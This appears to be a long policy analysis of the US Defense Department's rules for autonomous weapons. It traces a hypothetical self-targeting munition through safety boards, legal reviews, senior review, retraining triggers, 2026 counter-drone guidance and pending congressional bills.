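Fewer testers are now available to check the evidence, because Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30 in 2025. Government auditors found that the office was watching only 15 of about 110 active programs on one fast-track route (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). If the munition took that route, the approvers might have to rely on the Army's own account of its operational tests.

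### The commander's responsibility

A commander who launches the weapon in mode B is responsible for the decision to use it at that place and time. Under the Department of Defense's directive, anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the rules of engagement and the weapon's safety rules. Combatant commanders must also ensure that it is used in ways consistent with how it was designed, tested, certified and approved. The commander launching the weapon would have to judge whether buses are likely to enter the square during that half-hour, and whether dust or decoys make conditions differ from those in the tests.

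Commanders can learn some of what the engineers know from the weapon's safety rules, which the directive defines as guidance on safety issues that present "significant mishap risk". For example, a rule might forbid mode B within 2 km of a civilian road. The Army must also train commanders to understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy. But the directive does not require anyone to tell them the accepted risk level or the recogniser's error rate, so a commander could obey every rule without knowing how much risk remained.

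If mode B destroyed a bus after a careful decision to launch, the directive would not settle who was to blame. Its AI principles make personnel responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI, which could include the executive who accepted the risk as well as the commander. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, although earlier tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft and missiles. In a similar case today, the lead systems engineer would have to give investigators the relevant hazard analyses. If the program had rated the risk, investigators could also see who had accepted it.

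### The new organisations for uncrewed weapons

On 29 June 2026, Hegseth created a direct reporting portfolio manager for uncrewed systems, who answers to Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives this manager authority over smaller drones, most uncrewed boats, ground robots, and the AI and swarming software that controls them. Existing major programs stay with the services. The example munition would probably fall under the manager because it is a new, small uncrewed aircraft program.

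The manager is the milestone decision authority for these programs, sets their safety certification standards, and decides when they are ready for mass production. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. Only Hegseth and Feinberg take precedence over the manager on acquisition matters.

Hegseth's memo does not mention the senior review or say who accepts mishap risk. Instruction 5000.88 presumably still applies, so the Army's acquisition executive would accept a high risk for the munition, even though the Army must run the program as the manager directs. Either the manager or an Army portfolio executive could plausibly be the right official to accept a serious risk.

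The manager's control of safety certification also overlaps with the role of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees certification standards for autonomous weapons under the directive. The memo does not explain whose standards would prevail if the two disagreed.

An executive board will advise the manager. Its members include the Vice Chairman and the under secretaries for research and acquisition, but the memo does not list the under secretary for policy, the other senior approver. The board could be a good place for the approvers to learn about high risks, but they would also be helping to speed up production of weapons they are supposed to judge. Feinberg chairs the board and, as deputy secretary, can waive the senior review.

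The choice of risk measure matters more with mass production, because the risk level per flight is the same whether the Army launches ten munitions or 10,000. If mode B attacked a bus once in 2,000 flights, the risk would be serious by the standard's example probabilities, and a portfolio executive could accept it. Over 10,000 flights, that rate would lead to about five such attacks.

The Pentagon had not named the manager when it published the memo. Within 60 days of appointment, the manager must propose clear lines of responsibility and request any further powers. This would be a chance to settle who accepts risk. The Navy has since created its own portfolio manager for robotic and autonomous systems, who is meant to work with the Pentagon's manager, according to the U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026).

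The organisers of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command intend to discuss its acquisition and "service-like" powers with Congress by 31 December 2026. According to their memo, as reported by Vincent, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. Vincent's account does not indicate who would accept safety risks. If the command had its own acquisition executive, the same headquarters could supply the official who accepts a high risk, the user's representative who has to agree and the commander who launches the weapon. The representative's agreement would then no longer be a check from outside the organisation that bought the weapon.

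## How do safety boards, legal reviews and senior review fit together?

A weapon safety board, military lawyers and the senior Pentagon officials each examine the example munition with mode B, in which it chooses its own targets, before the US military fields it. These reviews are only loosely connected. The senior officials must verify that the lawyers have finished their review, but they don't have to verify that a safety board has certified the weapon.

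### The service safety boards

Each military service has its own weapon safety board. The Air Force's Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board dates from September 1965, four months after a disastrous explosion at Bien Hoa Air Base in South Vietnam. The boards have traditionally focused mainly on weapons that harm the people who store, carry and fire them.

The Air Force board has 14 voting members, who represent commands and agencies such as Air Combat Command, the special operations command and the service's operational test centre (Department of the Air Force, 2025). Seven members make a quorum, and the commands that would use the weapon must attend. The chair votes only to break a tie, and dissenting members can attach a minority report.

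Board members need expert knowledge of munitions, but no seat is reserved for a specialist in software or AI. The board must invite medical experts if a weapon contains chemical agents, depleted uranium or other biomedical hazards, but no similar rule covers experts in machine learning. If members think they lack the expertise to judge a weapon, the chair can postpone the review, so a cautious board could still insist on hearing from someone who understands the recogniser.

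Naval Sea Systems Command chairs the Navy's board, the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. A 2005 briefing published by NDIA listed members from the fleet, naval aviation, the Marine Corps, bomb disposal and the Naval Safety Center. The Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center's *Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board (WSESRB)* describes a seat for the center's industrial hygiene department, which fits the boards' traditional concern with people who work near weapons.

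The Navy board also uses smaller technical panels. According to a 2011 NDIA briefing, the panel for fuzes and ignition devices, staffed mostly from Navy laboratories, can go into more depth than the full board and saves the board time. Another panel covers software safety, which would be the natural place to examine a recogniser on a Navy weapon.

The Army has a main board for weapon systems and a separate Fuze Safety Review Board at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. Fuzes sense a target or respond to set conditions, such as elapsed time (Barth, 2026, *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes*). The fuze in the example munition could work perfectly and still set off the warhead against a bus, because the recogniser had already chosen the bus as the target.

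### What the Air Force board examines

The Air Force board holds three scheduled meetings a year. Programs must provide final design details, such as drawings, circuit diagrams and fault trees, at least 90 days before a meeting. Members normally get at least 25 days to read the safety studies. A program that misses a deadline could wait about four months for the next meeting, unless it pays the members' travel costs for an extra one.

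For a complex weapon, the main evidence is a detailed safety study. Safety engineers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida write most of these studies, although the board can accept one from another organisation with enough expertise. The studies usually begin after developmental or operational testing has started, but the first senior review takes place before formal development. The three officials would therefore normally have to decide on mode B without the board's full study.

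The board must also approve some tests, but only for weapons carried on Air Force or Space Force aircraft. If soldiers launched the example munition from a tube on the ground, its test flights would not need the board's approval.

It is less clear whether the board would examine how the recogniser chooses targets. The board's remit includes components that detect a target and send the signal to detonate the warhead. It covers guidance components only if they direct a munition from its launcher to "safe separation", the point where it can no longer endanger the people and aircraft that launched it. Steering towards a bus 3 km away happens well after that point, so the remit for guidance components would not cover it.

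The November 2025 changes to the board's rules require analysis of one hazard, "inadvertent warhead detonation", for every Air Force munition under its authority. An attack on the wrong vehicle is a different problem, because the warhead detonates when the software commands it to. The board uses the methods of MIL-STD-882E and could analyse such attacks as mishaps. But if it read its remit narrowly, it could certify mode B mainly because the munition would not explode in its crate or near its crew.

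### Whether the findings bind a program

The Air Force board makes recommendations, but the final decision belongs to the service's chief of safety. No new non-nuclear munition can enter the inventory without the chief's certification, even if another service has already approved it. The chief can also withdraw a certification if a weapon's safety features stop working well enough.

The Navy board makes recommendations to the systems commander or project manager responsible for the weapon. A serious hazard does not automatically stop a program in either service. If the Air Force cannot reduce a risk enough, the appropriate official can accept it, using the Air Force board's assessment.

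The November 2025 changes also created a faster route for urgent needs. The board's chair can sign a memorandum that lists each hazard and how often it is likely to occur, even if engineers have not finished verifying the safety features. Other officials then decide whether to accept the risks to aircraft and other systems. The program has up to 180 days to pursue full certification, or it must discuss alternatives with the chair. The changes were due to lapse on 13 November 2026 unless the Air Force wrote them into its permanent rules first.

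### Weapons that two services use

If the Army and the Air Force both bought the example munition, separate boards could reach different conclusions about the same battery or fuze. DoD Instruction 5000.69, which the Pentagon reissued in August 2023, addresses this with a joint review that produces one set of findings for weapons used by two or more DoD components.

The joint review works alongside the services' own procedures rather than adding another full review, according to *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Process*, a summary on the acquisition reference site AcqNotes. The joint review also covers weapons bought for urgent needs. The *DoD Safety Data Package Preparation Guide* describes the safety data package, a detailed file on the weapon, as the boards' primary tool for these reviews. For the example munition, one file could therefore serve both services. The Air Force would normally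 require its own certification, but its rules accept joint action with another service's board.

The perimeter device that blasts people with loud sound would need senior approval. It would not need a joint safety review, even if every service bought it, because Instruction 5000.69 excludes non-lethal weapons.

The instruction also assigns responsibilities for AI, and the joint weapon safety group includes the Pentagon's AI and test offices. Both offices also have seats on the working group that supports senior review. The safety boards have no seat there, so these two offices are the most obvious channel between the boards and the senior officials. If the safety group learned that the recogniser sometimes confused buses with tanks, someone from the test office could tell the working group, but the directive doesn't require them to.

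Lawyers are better placed because both the Pentagon's General Counsel and the legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs have representatives on the working group.

### The legal weapons review

A legal weapons review decides whether a weapon is consistent with the law of war and other applicable law. The United States has required such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, so it has no treaty obligation to follow Article 36. Pentagon directives on acquisition and the law of war require the U.S. reviews.

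Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, lawyers reviewing a weapon ask three main questions: whether the law specifically prohibits that class of weapon, whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate. If the weapon passes, they also consider whether the law restricts how forces may use it.

Mode B would probably pass the first two questions easily, because no treaty that binds the United States bans autonomous weapons as a class and the warhead is conventional. The third question, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, is harder. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if nobody can use it in a way that distinguishes military targets from civilians and avoids excessive civilian harm. A munition that often mistook buses for tanks might still be lawful to use in an empty desert, so the lawyers could approve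 it and recommend that commanders keep it away from towns.

A legal review can therefore approve a weapon with an error rate that would alarm a safety engineer, so legal approval is not evidence that the recogniser works well. Allowing such approvals is not a defect in the law, because many ordinary weapons are lawful in some places and unlawful in others.

### What lawyers need to know about the recogniser

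An overall accuracy figure would be of little use to the lawyers, because the number of mistaken attacks depends on what else is in the search area. Suppose the recogniser marks 95% of the armoured vehicles it scans and one in 200 of the other vehicles. In a desert square with 10 armoured vehicles and 20 others, it would mark on average 9.5 armoured vehicles and 0.1 others, so about 1% of its marks would be wrong. In a square with one armoured vehicle and 400 others, the averages would be 0.95 and two, so about 68% of its marks would be wrong.

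The lawyers would therefore need the error rate for each kind of vehicle and a realistic estimate of the traffic in the area where commanders intend to use the munition. They would also need to know whether the tests included dust, darkness and partly hidden vehicles, and whether civilian vehicles in that area look like those in the tests. A recogniser tested on European coaches might do much worse with locally built buses.

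A munition with a perfect recogniser could still attack something unlawfully. The law of war protects ambulances, and some military ambulances are armoured. If engineers trained the recogniser to find armoured vehicles, it would be working as designed when it marked an armoured ambulance. Lawyers would have to ask whether it could detect a red cross from the munition's usual height, or whether commanders could rule out ambulances in the area. They would need a similar answer about tank crews trying to surrender.

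### Preliminary and final reviews

The Department of Defense requires the services to coordinate both legal reviews with the Pentagon's General Counsel. The preliminary review comes before formal development, so it has to rely on the proposed design and intended use. For mode B, lawyers could object to searching a busy road, but they could not yet know how often the finished recogniser would mark a bus.

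The final legal review can draw on test results, but the directive does not specify which results the lawyers must see or require them to wait until operational testing ends. Senior officials must verify only that each review "has been completed", not that its conclusion was favourable. This omission matters little in practice, because another paragraph allows the services to support only weapons consistent with applicable law.

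### One timeline for the example munition

The table assumes that the Army and the Air Force both buy the munition with mode B and obtain no waiver.

| When | Check | Main question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early design | First contact with the safety boards | Which safety standards and tests apply? | Early design and known hazards |
| Before formal development | Preliminary legal review | Would the proposed weapon be lawful in its intended use? | Design, intended targets and places of use |
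| Before formal development | First senior review | Does the design allow appropriate human judgment, and are the test plans adequate? | Design, plans and preliminary legal review |
| During testing | Safety study | Which hazards remain, and how likely are they? | Drawings, fault trees and test results |
| Before fielding | Joint safety review and Air Force certification | Is the munition safe enough to store, carry and use? | Safety data package and safety study |
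| Before fielding | Final legal review | Is the finished weapon lawful, and does its use need restrictions? | Final design, intended use and test results |
| Before fielding | Second senior review | Do the tests, training and safety features support fielding? | Test results, safety features, training and final legal review |
| After fielding | Monitoring | Could changes in surroundings, data or use cause failures? | Data from operations |

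The lawyers must finish their review before the three senior officials can approve fielding, but the directive does not require the safety certification to come before or after that approval. The officials could therefore approve mode B before the Air Force board's next meeting, and the Air Force still could not add the weapon to its inventory until the board certified it.

Test results are the most important evidence the reviewers share, though each group would use them differently. If the munition dived on an empty bus during a test, safety engineers would ask how often that could happen. Lawyers would ask whether commanders could still direct the weapon at lawful targets, and senior officials would have to decide whether the failure was acceptable given the mission.

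None of these rules explicitly requires the three groups to examine the same version of the recogniser, so the program could retrain it after the lawyers read the test report and before the officials met. No check requires anyone to compare the reviewers' assumptions, either. The lawyers might approve mode B assuming that crews would never use it near a main road, while the testers measured its performance in a desert and the planners intended to use it along a highway.

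### Retraining after fielding

Suppose the enemy starts covering its tanks with tarpaulins a year after the system is fielded, and the recogniser misses most of them. Engineers retrain it with 5,000 pictures of covered tanks. In tests, it now finds 90% of covered tanks, up from 40%, but it also wrongly marks one in 50 covered farm lorries as tanks, up from one in 500.

| Check | What reopens it | Who decides |
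|---|---|---|
| Senior review | A substantial difference in algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures that takes the weapon outside its approval | The directive names nobody; in practice, probably the service that must submit the weapon |
| Legal review | An intended "modification" of the weapon | The directive names nobody; the service must ensure that reviews take place |
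| Air Force safety board | A modification to the munition | The board's executive secretary initially decides whether it needs a full or a shorter study |
| Joint safety review | A change that could affect the weapon's safety | The program manager or program executive officer can ask for a review |
| Testing | Any change after initial operational testing | The Pentagon's director of operational testing directs the work |

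The wording for senior review leaves the most room to argue that a retrained munition doesn't need a new review. The Army could argue that the munition still searches for the same tanks in the same desert, and that retraining is routine maintenance. A critic could reply that tarpaulins are a new countermeasure and that the algorithm has changed. The working group could advise on who was right, but only when a service or agency asks.

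The directive's list of changes covers what the weapon is for and how it works, not how well it performs, so it doesn't include the tenfold rise in mistakes about farm lorries. A program could therefore admit that the weapon had become more dangerous to civilians and still argue that the approval covered it.

The legal wording is stricter because it doesn't require a modification to be substantial. Taken literally, it would require a legal review for every retraining. For a small update, lawyers could confirm that the earlier review still applied, but for this update they should reconsider whether the munition can be used near farms.

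The directive's testing rules partly cover the problem. Testers must check that any later change has not weakened critical safety features, and they must look for new operating states (what the system is doing at a given moment, such as searching or diving). A change in how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system. This trigger is designed for changes in the program's logic and could easily miss a change in what the recogniser has learned. Retraining would leave the example munition with the same states and transitions, even though it would now dive on different vehicles.

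It makes sense not to repeat every review, because crews might otherwise spend months using a version of the recogniser with a known fault while the correction waited for a board meeting.

The senior officials could avoid some of this conflict by writing clearer limits into their approval. Under the directive, the need for a new review depends on whether a modified weapon falls outside "the scope of what was previously approved", and nothing prevents the officials from defining that scope with numbers. They could approve updates to mode B in advance as long as the recogniser marked no more than one in 500 farm lorries in a fixed set of tests. The version trained on tarpaulins would then clearly need a new review.

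### The counter-drone guidance of autumn 2026

In a memorandum dated 28 September 2026, Secretary Hegseth issued guidance that speeds up both safety and legal reviews, but only for counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the memorandum requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, will keep a collection of hazard assessments and approved safety measures for the services to use.

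*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) gives the department's account of the main changes. Lawyers should generally complete a review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and components must share completed reviews. A service must not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can grant interim or conditional approvals if testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable.

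The 10-day legal deadline gives lawyers less time, but it starts only when they have the information they need, so they could insist on seeing error rates for each kind of aircraft first. For safety reviews, the guidance mainly avoids duplication. It doesn't set a separate deadline for a weapon's first safety review, but if any approval authority fails to act within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office.

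Reviewers face more pressure to approve a request than to deny it. An official who denies a request must document the reasons and send them to the task force, and the department's account includes no similar duty for an official who approves one. Under the corrected memorandum of 5 November, officials must also record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. A reviewer with doubts about a weapon may find it easier to approve it with conditions than to deny it.

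The corrected version also sends legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel for the new portfolio managers. It removes a line about coordinating "a fielding review" with that deputy. The Pentagon gave Vincent no explanation, and the change does not necessarily mean that a review has been eliminated.

None of this speeds up approval of the example munition, which targets armoured vehicles. The published accounts also don't describe any change to senior review. Many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from that review anyway, because they are supervised defences or jammers.

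Retraining could also be a problem. A counter-drone gun might use a recogniser to tell drones from birds and light aircraft, and its makers would want to retrain the recogniser whenever new drones appeared. Under the guidance, an update needs a new safety review if it is a material change that creates a new risk. The services might not know whether an update creates a new risk until they test the new version against light aircraft.

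## Has the senior review changed what gets built?

No public evidence shows that the senior review has stopped, delayed or changed a weapon. By early December 2026, 14 years after the first version of the directive, the Pentagon had not publicly disclosed any approval, refusal or waiver. The review could still have had an effect, because a program might keep an operator choosing the targets just to avoid the review, which would leave no decision to disclose.

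### The public record

The clearest official statement is from 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* says this meant either that no program had the mix of autonomy and lethality that triggers the review, or that any such program had received a waiver. The statement would also be true if a service had wanted a mode like the example munition's mode B, which picks its own targets, but removed it after learning that it would need approval.

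Officials have been less forthcoming since. On 30 January 2023, five days after the new directive came out, an unnamed Pentagon official briefed advocacy groups and would not say whether any weapon had gone through the review. But according to Human Rights Watch, the official did say the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to see whether they needed a review. So officials were apparently applying the directive to real programs.

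In August 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks unveiled Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials mostly expected the United States to have such weapons within a few years. A drone can fly itself without choosing what to attack, so Replicator's size is not evidence of how many of its systems needed senior review, if any did.

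The Congressional Research Service has become more guarded too. In a 2022 version of its primer, it stated that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons and that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. In the March 2026 version, it says only that senior officials have not confirmed whether such weapons exist or are in development.

According to a July 2026 Just Security article, there were no known reports that the US military had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no known official denial. The article concludes from the directive that the military does not currently authorise such deployments. The directive does not establish this, because it allows them once the senior officials approve, and an approval could be secret.

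### Explanations for the lack of known cases

Some weapons may not have reached the first review. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. At the time, this phase included the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted ones, and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord ships. A service can therefore spend years on an autonomous weapon before it has to ask for approval. This explanation becomes weaker as programs mature and leave that phase.

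Low demand is another plausible explanation, especially for the early years. Missy Cummings, a roboticist and former Navy fighter pilot, told Bajak in 2023 that the Pentagon's AI mostly helped people understand what was happening, and that there was "no AI running around on its own". In 2026, the Congressional Research Service described lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development.

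Demand for uncrewed weapons has grown. The leaders of the project to create an Autonomous Warfare Command wrote on 30 November 2026 that its mission was to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", as Vincent reported. They also set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on robotics career fields. This does not prove that commanders want weapons to choose targets, but heavy jamming gives them a reason to, because an operator cannot direct a weapon that has lost its radio link.

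Some manufacturers and units keep people in charge of weapons that could do more alone, such as Anduril's Altius drones and AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition. Early versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a chosen target after losing their data link, but operators still piloted them until the final dive. Just Security attributes such restraint partly to technical weaknesses, including vulnerability to hacking and unexpected interactions with the surroundings. A sensible designer might therefore have made the same choice without the directive.

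The exemption for supervised defenses, in place since 2012, largely explains the 2019 statement, because it covers the best-known American weapons that can choose their own targets, such as Patriot and Aegis. The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles dates only from 2023, so it cannot explain that statement, but it could be keeping newer weapons out of the review.

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the newer exemption made autonomous weapons much easier to use, because the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work".

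There is no public evidence of a waiver. But until the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon did not have to tell Congress about waivers, so an earlier one could have gone unreported.

Secrecy could hide approvals as well as waivers. The change from a plain "no weapon" in 2019 to a refusal to comment in 2023 might mean that a real case had come up in between, or it might equally reflect a general rule against discussing particular weapons. If officials refused to comment only when they had something to hide, each refusal would reveal that they did, so a blanket refusal is weak evidence either way.

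These explanations can all be partly true, but different records would support each of them.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Weapons are still experimental | Schedules showing that no relevant program has reached formal development |
| Little demand | Military requirements that never ask for weapons to choose targets |
| Programs avoid the review | Drafts that drop an autonomous mode and give the review as the reason |
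| Exemptions | The exemption records that programs have had to keep since 2023 |
| Waivers | Notices to Congress, and the deputy secretary's files from earlier years |
| Secrecy | Classified records of approvals or refusals |

Low demand and the exemption for supervised defenses seem enough to explain the record up to 2019. There is too little public evidence about the years since 2023 to choose between the explanations.

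Only some of these records would show whether the review changes designs. If the Army dropped mode B a month after learning that the mode needed two senior approvals, and an internal memo cited that requirement as the reason, the review would have changed what the Army built. If the Army dropped mode B because the recogniser kept marking buses as tanks, the change would have come from testing.

### Human Rights Watch's criticisms and the replies

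Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, considers the 2023 directive an inadequate response to autonomous weapons. It objects that officials can waive the review and that outsiders cannot tell who decides whether a weapon needs one. With Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, it asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees after a waiver, but this requirement does not limit the number of waivers.

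Critics also object to the directive's scope. It binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, or to police and border agencies. It also allows sales to other countries under existing export procedures, after which the United States no longer has exclusive control of the weapon. The Pentagon could tighten its own rules on sales, but it has no power to regulate the police or the CIA. That would fall to the president and Congress, and Human Rights Watch calls for a national law.

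The deepest disagreement is over human control. Human Rights Watch wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and weapons that by their nature choose and attack targets without "meaningful human control". It wants other autonomous weapons kept under meaningful human control. The directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and senior officials can approve both kinds of weapon the group wants to ban.

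The 2023 version of the directive removed some references to "control". At the January 2023 briefing, the Pentagon official said that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that concentrating on judgment was "cleaner". But Human Rights Watch points out that the directive doesn't explain what level of judgment is appropriate.

"Meaningful human control" is just as ambiguous, according to Just Security. A supporter of mode B could argue that a commander exercises meaningful control by choosing the square and the half-hour in which the munition searches. An opponent could reply that nobody sees the vehicle before the munition hits it. Replacing one phrase with the other would not settle this disagreement, although a ban on targeting people would be easier to apply.

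The US government's main argument against a ban is that autonomy could save lives. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the government argued that automated functions for identifying and attacking targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. That is a good reason not to ban every such weapon in advance, but it supports a particular weapon only if tests show that the weapon is more accurate. Outsiders cannot check for those results because no review has been published.

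Human Rights Watch's criticism of the new definition of an unintended engagement is less convincing. The 2012 text covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the 2023 text refers to force "against" them. The group worried that the directive would no longer cover indirect harm, such as what civilians suffer when infrastructure is damaged. The official at the briefing replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The new text still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so it is not limited to weapons aimed at the wrong target.

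The directive's defenders and critics agree that the 2023 version made the approval process easier to navigate, but they disagree about whether that is an improvement. In Scharre's view, it filled a gap by supplying the "mechanics" for carrying out reviews. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and would help the United States develop autonomous weapons. Both can be right, because if the old process was so vague that programs avoided it, some autonomous weapons may have been held back without anyone checking whether they were safe.

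### The Anthropic dispute

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons, which raised the question of whether companies would accept the directive as a safeguard. The conservative news site Townhall (2026) reported that the company would not let the military put the models to "all lawful use" and was also concerned about mass surveillance.

The directive does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, so "all lawful use" could have included a weapon like mode B once the senior officials had approved it. Anthropic still wanted its own limit, which suggests that it did not consider the review enough protection, although its stated objection was to the models' reliability, not to the directive.

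The Pentagon argued that it needed flexibility. According to Townhall, a senior defense official told Reuters that overly strict limits in AI contracts could "threaten military missions". The official said the military had to keep up with China, Russia and rapid changes in drone warfare. It is reasonable to worry that a supplier with a veto could block a use that accountable officials had reviewed and approved. But the supplier may know more than those officials about how its model fails.

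Officials did cite the directive as a safeguard a few months later, when Trump's order to revise it drew attention. The Pentagon official who told NOTUS that the directive keeps a human "in the loop" added that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". A company that took "in the loop" to mean that an operator picks each target would have been relying on a requirement that isn't in the directive.

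Anthropic's models were already helping troops identify likely targets, a use the senior review probably doesn't cover. NOTUS wrote that Anthropic's Claude had reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war in Iran. Townhall described a separate policy that requires military leaders to check AI-generated suggestions independently, but experts have warned that it could be hard to enforce in fast-moving combat.

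### What the Pentagon must report to Congress

Congress should know more about the senior review than the public does. Section 1066 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to send the congressional defense committees a "comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal ..." every year through 2029. The committees also receive the notices of waivers and of changes to the directive.

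Together, these reports should show the committees whether secret approvals or recent waivers explain the lack of public cases. They are less likely to reveal a program that dropped an autonomous mode before applying, because it would have no approval or deployment to report. To find those programs, members of Congress would probably have to ask the services which requirements they had abandoned, or ask the working group which programs had sought its advice.

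### The 2026 bills

In 2026, several members of Congress wanted to put limits on autonomous weapons into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the armed services committees that the Pentagon could rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. The group asked for a law requiring meaningful human oversight of any AI-enabled system involved in lethal force.

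Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June, according to a comparison published by Just Security. Some would go much further than the directive:

- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would bar the Pentagon from deploying most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.
- Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would give a human commander the final say on any course of action an autonomous weapon takes. It would also require detailed records of how the military selected targets and would protect whistleblowers, Gizmodo reported.
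- The AI Guardrails Act would prohibit three military uses of AI, one of which is launching or detonating nuclear weapons, according to Senator Slotkin's office (2026).

Schiff's bill would make mode B nearly the same as mode A, because a commander would have to approve the attack. Gillibrand's bill might ban mode B outright, depending on its exceptions.

The Senate Armed Services Committee took a milder approach in its draft of the annual defense bill, finished on 10 June. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the draft would also write the senior review into law. Most of the text follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. It also draws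 on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds a list of features that weapons must have. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control if something fails. The weapon must send them enough data to monitor it and must record how it selected its targets. Under the draft, mode B would need at least an abort button and a working data link, neither of which the directive requires. A version designed to fly out of radio contact might not meet these requirements.

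Those features would not guarantee good judgment. NOTUS criticised the draft for not detailing what human judgment would look like, and an operator with a well-designed abort button might still have only two seconds to use it. The required records would help investigators more, because after an attack on a bus, for example, they could see what the recogniser had detected.

The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record could reveal problems that the senior officials had not anticipated, such as a munition that repeatedly dived towards farm lorries and broke off at the last moment. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

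A Senate bill, S. 4784, could also make the checks happen earlier. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, the bill would require rules on testing and human oversight before the Pentagon builds a prototype of an autonomous weapon. The directive's first review comes later than that.

A draft from the House Armed Services Committee instead includes a section on updating the Pentagon's policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and another that would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Updating a policy leaves more of the wording to the Pentagon than writing the review into law would.

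The House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before because they objected to the war in Iran, not to the rules on autonomous weapons. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill, which made agreement with the Senate harder.

The Senate committee's bill would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. On 30 November, the officials setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command were still making plans in case Congress did not pass the legislation they needed. If the Senate committee's provisions became law, the Pentagon could no longer abolish the senior review just by revising the directive.

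## What do the Pentagon's AI principles add to the review?

The AI principles add one condition to each stage of senior review for weapons that use AI. Programs that took the principles seriously would have to define what their AI is for, record where its training data came from and keep a way to shut it off. MIL-STD-882E explicitly requires little of this. But the Pentagon's detailed advice on meeting the principles is voluntary, and the department's current leaders have made speed the priority.

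### The five principles

The Secretary of Defense adopted the principles on 21 February 2020, during President Trump's first term. The Department of Defense reprints them in the directive, where they apply to any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon:

- **Responsible:** People use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- **Equitable:** The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
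- **Traceable:** The relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and design documents.
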